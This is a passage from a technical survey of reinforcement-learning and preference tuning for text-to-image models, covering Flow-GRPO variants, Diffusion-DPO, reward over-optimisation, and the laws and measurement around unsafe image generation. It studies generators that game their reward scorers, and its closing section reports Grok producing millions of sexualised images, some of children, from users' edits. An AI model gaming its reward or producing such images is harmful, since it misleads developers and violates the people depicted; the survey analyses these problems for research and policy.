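The last two rows suggest that the model learned something more general than how to draw particular objects, but their scores come from the same checker that supplied the reward. T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, is a more independent test. On it, the same model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its counting score from 0.593 to 0.675, while its texture score fell slightly. Counting improved much less than on GenEval, but the improvement did extend to different prompts.

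A reward for spelling raised accuracy on signs from 59% to 92%, and using PickScore as the reward raised the average PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31. The model reached a GenEval score of 95% with or without the KL penalty. The penalty slowed training, but the images were visibly worse without it.

### Giving each step its own credit

Flow-GRPO applies the same advantage to every step in generating an image. If an early step adds a fourth cup and a later step removes it, the final image scores well and training reinforces both steps. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, researchers have published more than 200 papers building on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, and one of their main themes is assigning credit to each step separately.

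Several methods from 2026 score the image that each unfinished latent would lead to. They take the latent, complete the denoising with the deterministic sampler, and give the result to the reward model. Suppose a picture takes only three steps, and the completed images score as follows:

| | Initial noise | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the completed image | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

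The gain of a step is the score after it minus the score before it. Before any normalisation, three ways of assigning credit give:

| Step | Flow-GRPO: final reward | Gain of the step | TP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

The gains add up to 0.30, the difference between the final score and the score at the start. Raising the gains therefore raises the final score, as long as the initial noise stays the same.

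*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the final reward with these gains and compares them across the group at each step. The gains also showed that, with Flow-GRPO's standard noise setting, nearly every image lost score at one of the last steps, so there were hardly any gains to reinforce there. DenseGRPO therefore sets the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

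DenseGRPO needs accurate scores. Completing each image in a single step made it worse than Flow-GRPO, probably because reward models are unreliable on blurred images. Using all the remaining steps worked best but was slower: 20 rounds of training took 19 GPU hours instead of 11. The resulting model had a PickScore of 24.64, compared with 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. It scored 97% on GenEval, compared with 95%, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.01 to 3.83.

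*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) also uses gains, with two differences. First, all images in a group start from the same initial noise, so their rewards differ only because of later random moves. Second, it computes advantages using one mean and one standard deviation for all steps together. Early steps tend to have larger gains because they settle the layout, and using shared statistics keeps their influence larger. Normalising each step separately took longer to reach a similar final reward.

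When Savani and colleagues trained on PickScore and tested on GenEval, their method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Each round of training is slower because the method completes and scores many extra images. With PickScore, generation took 24.4 seconds per round instead of 13.7, and with ImageReward it took 29.8 instead of 7.9. The method still converged 20% to 40% sooner overall because it needed fewer rounds. In a run of 400 GPU hours with GenEval as the reward, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO eventually reaches 0.95, so this result shows faster learning rather than a higher final score.

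A step's own gain can understate its importance. In the example, step 2 raises the score by only 0.05, but it ends the decline and is followed by a large gain. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TP-GRPO, which identifies such turning points. A step counts as a turning point if it moves the score with the overall trend after the previous step moved it against the trend. Its credit is then the whole change from that point to the end, here 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. Similarly, a step that starts a lasting decline gets a larger penalty. However, the method does not establish whether step 2 caused the later gain. Step 3 might have helped just as much after a different step 2.

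Tong and colleagues reran Flow-GRPO on their own hardware and compared it with two versions of TP-GRPO. Flow-GRPO scored 24.02 on PickScore, and the better version of TP-GRPO scored 24.73. TP-GRPO also stayed ahead when both had the same training time. On GenEval, the gain was at most 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Their rerun also casts doubt on the size of DenseGRPO's lead. Deng and colleagues compared their result with the PickScore of 23.31 from the original Flow-GRPO paper, which gave a lead of 1.33. Against the rerun's 24.02, the lead would be 0.62. That figure is not reliable either, because the two teams' set-ups may differ. A fair comparison would train every method in the same way.

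Branching is another way to find out which steps matter. The sampler makes several different moves from the same latent, finishes each image, and compares the scores. The images share everything up to that point, so differences in their average scores reflect the move and what followed it. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that TreeGRPO, which works this way, trained 2.4 times as fast with no loss of alignment quality. A related method, G²RPO, adds noise at only one random step per round and keeps the rest deterministic, so changes in the result can be traced to the noise at that step.

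### Learning directly from pairs

All of these methods generate new images throughout training and need a reward for each. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on a fixed collection of preference pairs, without generating new images or computing rewards. Its loss is derived from the objective that most tuning methods share.

For that objective, the ideal tuned model is p(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp( r(c, x)/β ) / Z(c), where Z(c) makes the probabilities for prompt c sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

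r(c, x) = β · log( p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) + β · log Z(c)

The tuned model therefore implies a reward of its own: an image has a high reward if the tuned model makes it more often than the original did. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(c), which nobody can compute, cancels out. Putting the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

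L = −log σ( β · log( p_θ(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c) ) − β · log( p_θ(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c) ) )

where x_w is the preferred image and x_l the other one. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers first developed for language models. A language model can compute these probabilities exactly. A diffusion model, with its many possible denoising paths, cannot.

Diffusion-DPO gets around this in three moves:

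1. It applies the objective to whole denoising paths instead of finished images. The probability of a path is a product of simple Gaussian steps, so its logarithm is a sum.
2. The loss then needs an average over the paths that could have led to a given image. These are hard to sample, so the method substitutes the forward process, which simply adds noise to the image.
3. It picks one step at random instead of adding up all of them. Because −log σ is a convex function, this gives an upper bound on the loss, and lowering the bound is a reasonable substitute for lowering the loss itself.

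For a Gaussian step, a higher log-probability means a smaller squared distance between the predicted and actual result. After the substitution, that distance becomes the familiar denoising error. Write e_θ(x) = ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² for the tuned model's error on a noisy copy of image x, and e_ref(x) for the original model's error. The final loss is

L = −E[ log σ( −B · ( [ e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w) ] − [ e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l) ] ) ) ]

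where B combines β, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The difficult ratio of probabilities has become a difference between two errors that are easy to measure.

At the start, the tuned and original models are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose B = 1,000 and the original model's error is 0.100 on both images. After some training, the tuned model's error falls to 0.098 on the preferred picture of three cups and rises to 0.101 on the picture of four. The expression in round brackets is then −0.003, and the loss drops to 0.05.

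The loss would be the same if the error had risen to 0.102 on the preferred picture and to 0.105 on the other. Diffusion-DPO can therefore lower its loss while the model gets worse at both images, as long as its error rises more on the rejected one. Developers can't detect this from the loss, so they have to look at the images the model generates.

Training takes little compute because, for each pair, the tuned and original networks each process two noisy images without running the full sampler. Human raters preferred Wallace and colleagues' tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL to the original, even when the original was used with an extra refinement model. For flow-matching models, the method uses errors in the predicted velocity instead of errors in the predicted noise.

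D3PO, by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), applies the same idea to the steps the model took when generating an image. The model generates two images, a person picks one, and each step that led to the chosen image counts as preferred to the corresponding step for the other. This uses exact step probabilities instead of the forward-process substitute, but it requires saving the latents and only works with images from the model itself. Like Flow-GRPO, it also assigns credit imprecisely, because a bad step that led to a good image counts as a good one. Yang and colleagues used D3PO to reduce deformities such as malformed hands, which were hard to capture in a reward model at the time.

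Pairs are not always available. An app may only know that a user liked one image and disliked another for a different prompt. Diffusion-KTO, by Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), learns from such single judgements by maximising

E[ U( s · ( β · log( p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) / p_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t, c) ) − Q ) ) ]

where s is 1 for a liked image and −1 for a disliked one. Q is a reference level, estimated from the average divergence between the two models. U is an S-shaped function, which Li and colleagues borrowed from economic research on how people value gains and losses. It levels off at both ends, so images that the model already handles well, or very badly, have less influence than those in between. Likes and dislikes are easier to collect than pairs, but they bring back the problem that people differ in how readily they press "like".

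Some recent work changes the pairs and leaves the rest of the method mostly the same. For example, Chen and colleagues' 2026 method pairs professional photographs with partly redrawn copies. In a loss like Diffusion-DPO's, if training adds the same noise to both pictures, the errors largely cancel wherever the pictures agree, so most of the signal comes from the redrawn part. An ordinary pair of cup pictures differs everywhere, so the loss cannot distinguish a preference about the number of cups from one about the light.

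### How the methods compare

Liu and colleagues tested four update rules on the same model, with the same number of images per prompt. One trained only on the best image in each group, one used reward weights, one applied the DPO loss to the best and worst images, and the fourth was Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO did best by a clear margin on both GenEval and PickScore. DPO came second when the images came from a recent copy of the model, refreshed every 40 updates, and did worse when they came only from the original model. Reward weighting did not improve over time. Flow-GRPO is the team's own method, but they did search for a good value of β for DPO, its closest competitor.

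Fresh images probably help because the model's mistakes change as it improves, while training on a fixed set of pairs keeps correcting old ones. But fresh images need new judgements, which at this scale have to come from a reward model or a checker. DPO with fresh images therefore no longer avoids using a reward model, and it loses much of its cost advantage.

| Method | What it learns from | Main strength | Main drawback |
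|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted training | Any reward | Simple to add to existing training | Learns little from bad images |
| DDPO, DPOK | Any reward | Can use rewards without a gradient | Needs many images |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | Rewards with a gradient | Few training steps | High memory use, or weak guidance on layout |
| Flow-GRPO | Any reward | Large gains on flow models | Many images per prompt, same credit for every step |
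| DenseGRPO, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, TP-GRPO | Any reward that can score completed drafts | Learns faster from each image | Extra denoising and scoring |
| Diffusion-DPO | Pairs from any source | No image generation during training | Fixed pairs become outdated |
| D3PO | Pairs that the model generated | Exact step probabilities | Saved latents and new judgements |
| Diffusion-KTO | Likes and dislikes | Data that is easy to collect | People use "like" differently |

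Developers of released models have used several of these methods. Esser and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Diffusion-DPO, training only small add-on matrices. *Seedream 2.0* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a report on ByteDance's image model, describes directly maximising the scores from several reward models, in the style of ReFL. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes using DPO for most of the preference training, because it needs little enough compute to run on a large scale, followed by a smaller amount of GRPO for refinement.

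## Why higher reward scores can mean worse images

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a generator can raise its score without making better images. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Score and quality usually rise together early in training, but later the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls. One way to write this is

r(c, x) = u(c, x) + e(c, x)

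where u is the true value of image x for prompt c, and e is the scorer's error. Training can raise r through either term. Suppose a scorer has learned that people like vivid colours. At first, training brightens dull cups and people agree that the pictures have improved. After that, more saturation might lower u by 0.2 but raise e by 0.3. The score still goes up by 0.1, so training continues in that direction.

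A scorer's accuracy on a test set is a poor measure of this risk, because training moves the generator towards images unlike those in the test set.

### How different rewards change the images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared rewards for training Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. They trained separate copies for about 3,000 steps, each with a different reward: the preference scorer HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, or HPSv2 and the detector together. They tracked eight scores during training.

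Each reward mainly improved the scores that resembled it. Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and a separate aesthetic score, but objects and their relations matched the prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the judge raised that reward but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and a measure of image quality. Training on the combination gave smaller, steadier gains. No reward consistently raised PickScore, VQAScore or a third general score, UnifiedReward.

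The changes in the images fit these results. HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours and showy backgrounds, even when combined with the detector. The detector and the judge led to simple scenes focused on one or two objects. All four set-ups produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Ratings by GPT-4o on WISE, the benchmark of implied knowledge, suggest that the harm depends on how good the model was before training. Training on HPSv2 raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version, even though the larger model's aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65. A weak model may have so much to learn that even a flawed reward improves it overall.

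### Most rewards overlook malformed objects

To find out why malformed objects appeared under every reward, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A scorer earned 1 point for ranking the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
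| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

MANIQA and aesthetic scores were higher for the flawed image more often than not. The detector seldom scored the flawed image higher, but it gave both images the same score in most pairs. A generator trained on the detector's score therefore loses no reward for drawing a bent racket, as long as the detector still recognises a racket.

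ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues' own scorer, uses a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability that the model answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and used about 200 labelled images to improve the question it is given. A program repeatedly showed a language model some of the scorer's mistakes, had it rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question lists faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

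### The same pattern in diffusion models

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found over-optimisation in two flow-matching models. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, a closely related method, both without a KL penalty. They averaged three other scores (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward) into an index on which the original model scores 1. The last column gives the index for their method, GRPO-Guard, at a similar reward.

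| Model and reward | Reward before | Reward after | Quality index | Index with GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

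When the model was optimized for the text-rendering reward, lettering gradually filled more of the picture and the rest of the scene disappeared. Optimizing for PickScore raised the index, but the model produced distorted bodies and almost the same face from different random seeds. PickScore and the scorers in the index all reflect human preferences, so they may miss the same flaws.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly misleading result from training FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward. ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic score all rose slightly above the original model's. But around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated, and the GenEval score for counting fell from 72% to 63%. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. A rise in several preference scores is therefore weak evidence of better images unless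 people also look at the images.

### Loss of variety

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety FLUX.1-dev lost in training. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts that ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts and kinds of lighting or tone. These are the results after training with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward:

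| Model | HPSv2.1 score | Similarity of faces (lower is better) | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Range of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

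Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost about three quarters of the range of styles. SRPO, another tuning method, kept more variety, but its reward ended up below the original model's. Because the prompts ask for different things, these figures partly measure a failure to follow instructions. They do not measure how much images vary when someone repeats the same prompt, for which the evidence is mostly visual, such as the repeated faces after training on PickScore.

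HPSv2.1 scores an image by comparing its embedding with the prompt's embedding. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. So in their method, D²-Align, they learned a vector that adjusts the prompt's embedding in a similar way, froze it, and trained the generator on the corrected score. The method adds a training stage of about 2,000 steps.

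Other methods reward variety directly. DiverseGRPO, described in Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods, sorts the images for a prompt into clusters and gives each image a bonus of λ divided by the size of its cluster. If λ is 0.7 and seven of eight cup pictures fall into one cluster, each of the seven gets a bonus of 0.1 and the eighth gets 0.7. According to the survey, this method raised a measure of variety by 13% to 18% at equal quality. But the bonus does not depend on why an image is unusual, so the eighth picture would get the larger bonus even if it differed only in having the wrong number of cups.

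### Whether reward gradients make it worse

Hong and colleagues report that Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to over-optimisation than policy-gradient methods. This is plausible because the reward's gradient can lead directly to pixel changes that raise the score but that nobody would want.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, also describe policy gradients as less prone to the problem, but their own comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows a smaller difference than this suggests. They trained the model on an aesthetic score with AlignProp, which follows the reward's gradient, and with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. At the same score of about 7, both produced images with repetitive styles, backgrounds and sunlight. DDPO also over-optimised more when it made 100 updates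 per round instead of 2, so the number of updates matters as well as the choice of method.

The results on FLUX.1-dev suggest the opposite. D²-Align, which follows reward gradients, kept far more variety than the two policy-gradient methods, but it also used a corrected reward and reached a lower score. The evidence here does not support a general ranking of the two kinds of method. A fair test would train both on the same uncorrected reward and have people judge the images at equal scores.

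### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the original model, whether it improves the images or exploits the scorer. A high penalty weight (β) slows training and may prevent the model from ever reaching the useful gains, while a low one allows over-optimisation. Developers have to find a value for each reward by trial and error.

The usual penalty is also a weak defence of variety. If the tuned model made only a tenth of the original's range of images, in their original proportions, it would pay just β · log 10, or 2.3β. A method called DDRL, which Liu and colleagues describe, instead uses

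KL( p_data ‖ p_θ )

where p_data is the distribution of real training images. This becomes very large if the tuned model almost stops producing images that are common in the data. The developers of DDRL tested it in more than a million hours of GPU time. Its cost is that training needs suitable real images, and it also holds the model to any faults in them.

Early stopping requires no change to the training method, but someone has to keep inspecting images, and stopping early gives up any later improvement. Developers also cannot assume that a stopping point from one model will suit another. With HPSv2 as the reward, images from FLUX.1-dev deteriorated around step 160, while Janus-Pro's scores held up until about step 1,200.

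### Combining rewards

A second reward can block some of the ways to exploit the first. When Wang, Li and colleagues added CLIP similarity to HPSv2, FLUX.1-dev scored 65% on GenEval instead of 59%, and the oversaturation was milder but still present. Hong and colleagues saw the same partial improvement when they combined HPSv2 with the object detector.

Each extra reward takes more computation, and developers have to choose its weight. Combining rewards also does little to correct a fault that all of them miss. HPSv2 was close to chance on the artifact pairs and the detector mostly gave ties, so adding their scores could not reliably penalise malformed objects.

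### Comparing images instead of scoring them

Wang, Li and colleagues blame much of the problem on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny differences in score into full-sized advantages. Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares every pair of images for a prompt, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

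where G is the number of images. On FLUX.1-dev, Pref-GRPO scored 69.5% on UniGenBench, compared with 63.6% for training on UnifiedReward's scores, and the images did not become dark. With eight images, each prompt needs 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With sixteen images it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

The team also converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. This removed most of the drift toward darker images but raised the UniGenBench score only to 64.3%, so most of the benchmark gain came from the better judge.

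The explanation for the reduced drift is less convincing than the result. Four images with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Because GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as with the raw scores. Win rates may instead help by limiting the influence of outliers. If one image scores far above seven equal ones, its advantage is 2.65 with raw scores, but with win rates the top image in a full ranking of eight gets only 1.53.

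Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, start from the same diagnosis but do nearly the opposite. They remove the division within each prompt and use

A_i = sign(Δr_i) · |Δr_i|^{1+γ}

where Δr_i is the image's reward minus the group's mean and γ is a positive number. With γ = 1, a difference one tenth as large has one hundredth of the influence. They then rescale across the whole batch to keep training stable. On FLUX.1-dev this gave a GenEval score of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. The method makes large differences count for more, so it could backfire when an image earns a very high score by exploiting a flaw. Since Pref-GRPO limits outliers and this method strengthens them, the success of both suggests that researchers do not yet fully understand the cause.

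### Repairing the clipping

GRPO-Guard addresses a fault in Flow-GRPO's clipping, which should stop an update once a step has become much more or less likely. Let d be the change in the mean of a denoising step since the model generated the images. With the step size h, noise strength σ_t and random noise z from Flow-GRPO's sampler, the logarithm of the probability ratio ρ is

log ρ = −‖d‖² / (2σ_t² h) − (d · z) / (σ_t √h)

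The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so ρ tends to fall below 1. For steps that led to good images, ρ then rarely reaches the upper limit. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' measurements of Flow-GRPO, the upper limit never took effect, so nothing restrained the reinforcement of high-scoring images. GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and multiplies the rest by σ_t√h, which makes the limits work similarly at every noise level. It also reweights the steps, which cuts the variation in their gradient sizes from about twentyfold to 2.5-fold.

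This requires no extra reward model or KL penalty, but developers need to choose new clipping limits, and correcting the ratios slightly slowed the rise in reward. The quality index improved in all five set-ups, as the earlier table shows, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval it was still 11% below the original model's. Wang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot correct a reward that gives high scores to the wrong images.

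### Credit for each step and neuron resets

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose TDPO-R, which trains a small second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished image. The training signal for each denoising step is the actual reward minus this prediction, so it depends on the step as well as the finished image.

The critic can overfit to early training data, so TDPO-R periodically resets the critic's active neurons (those that respond to the current images) to random starting values. Resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, which surprised the researchers because earlier reinforcement learning work had found such resets helpful. They guess from this result that dormant neurons keep the critic from fitting the reward too closely.

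In experiments that trained on the aesthetic score and checked the results with ImageReward, the resets worked better than a KL penalty. The drawbacks are a second network to train and a reset schedule to choose. The experiments used only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured over-optimisation mainly with other scorers, which can share the reward's flaws.

### Adding a reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues also added ArtifactReward to each of their training rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing mixture of four rewards. For the smaller Janus-Pro, GPT-4o's ratings on WISE changed as follows:

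| Training reward | Realism without ArtifactReward | Realism with it | Aesthetic score without it | Aesthetic score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Realism rose in every case, including for the larger model. The aesthetic score fell whenever the original reward included HPSv2. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, some of the drop does not reflect worse images, though a user who wants a vivid poster may disagree.

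The extra reward requires running a vision-language model on every training image. The reward also misranks about one in five artifact pairs, and a model trained for long enough could learn to exploit those mistakes too. All these training results are for Janus-Pro. A diffusion model may produce different artifacts, such as the stripes DanceGRPO left in images from FLUX.1-dev, so developers would probably need to collect new examples and tune the question again.

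## What safety standards require and how compliance is measured

Researchers need a rule before they can test whether an image is allowed. The rule may come from the law, the provider or a deployer, which is the website, business or community that uses the generator.

### Which rules depend on context

| Rule | Usual source | What can make an image acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No sexual abuse images of children | Law | Nothing, for ordinary users. Narrow exceptions cover police work and, in some places, safety tests |
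| No intimate images of real people without consent | Law | The person's consent |
| Disclosure of synthetic media | Law | A mark or label |
| No gore, hate, promotion of self-harm or political deception | Mostly provider policy | Purpose and audience |
| Local rules, such as no weapons in a children's app | Deployer or community | Whatever the deployer decides |

Only the first rule is close to absolute. An intimate picture of a real adult can be legal or illegal depending on whether that person agreed to it, which nobody can tell from the image alone. Context matters even more for provider policies. A picture of a deep wound may belong in a first-aid manual but not in a children's story, and a fake photograph of a politician's arrest can be satire or deception depending on where it appears. Some countries also have laws on these subjects, such as Germany's restrictions on Nazi symbols.

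One company's standard can also vary by place. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 2026 post in which Elon Musk described the rule for Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. With adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, but not of real ones. The rule would vary with local law. Deployers can set stricter rules than the provider does, but they are still bound by the law.

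### Laws on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual abuse images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* (2026) describes how the ban became law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

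A general-purpose generator does not break the ban merely because someone could misuse it. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), a provider may not market a system intended to make such images. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without significant technical modification, if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently rare.

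Providers therefore need evidence that their safeguards work, but the law sets no maximum failure rate. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not cover the new bans. It is also unclear how the bans apply to some open-weight models, because loading a small add-on file can give a model new abilities in minutes, and a court might or might not call that a significant modification. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the bans are meant to address real harms but criticises lawmakers for rushing them through the wrong process.

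British law covers both users and toolmakers. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children, including programs, electronic files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. As of August 2026, the official text showed this offence as not yet in force.

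A separate section of the act, *Purported intimate image generators*, bans making or supplying nudification tools. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists "image generators" among the provisions in force. The entry concerns intimate images, so it probably refers to this ban rather than the one on tools for child abuse images.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act targets publication, so it does not directly require developers of image generators to prevent people from making such images. Separate federal laws ban producing or possessing sexual abuse images of children.

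### Disclosure of synthetic images

The AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic images, for example with watermarks or metadata. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Deployers who publish deepfakes must disclose that the images are artificial, with lighter requirements for obvious art or satire.

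The disclosure rule requires a mark on every generated image, even a harmless picture of three red cups, and a mark does not make a prohibited intimate image legal. Testing for disclosure therefore differs from testing for prohibited content. Testers check whether the mark is present and whether software can still detect it after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the image.

### Grok in January 2026

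In late December 2025, the social network X added a feature that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok. People could turn a stranger's ordinary photograph into a sexualised one and post it there. Grok may not use diffusion for this, because in 2024 xAI described its image model Aurora as autoregressive. But the laws do not depend on how a generator works, and diffusion models can edit photographs too.

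The most widely cited figures come from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including some 23,000 of children. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted to X in that time. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people. To count sexualised images of children, researchers manually reviewed images that an AI-assisted process had picked out, and found 101.

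Random sampling makes the larger figure uncertain by only about 30,000 either way. Errors by the AI tool matter more. The Center gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, where

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, and R is recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. An F1 of 95% could mean that P is 91% and R is 99.4%, in which case the true total would be about 2.7 million. If P were 99.4% and R were 91%, it would be about 3.3 million. The estimate of "about 3 million" is therefore reasonable, but the Center's figure of 3,002,712 has far more digits than the method justifies.

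The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Manual review removed false alarms but could not recover images the first step had missed. The reviewers also counted only people clearly under 18, so the true number may well be higher.

Many of the 3 million images were probably legal. The Center's definition of "sexualised" includes people in underwear or swimwear, while the EU ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The researchers did not collect the prompts or original pictures, so their figures do not show how many images were edits of real photographs, how many people had consented, or how many originals were already sexualised.

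The company restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on editing pictures to undress people on 14 January. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make such images but does not change what the tool will make for those who pay. Virginia alleges that users could still produce abusive images after the 9 January restriction.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes a European Commission investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks before launch. Irish and British data protection authorities also opened inquiries into how the company had handled people's data and whether it had built in enough safeguards.

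Several lawsuits followed, but none had established the facts by early December 2026. In July, new plaintiffs joined a class action against xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, and Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports their allegation that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) covers a similar allegation by an abuse survivor. Musk denied knowing that Grok had ever produced naked images of minors.

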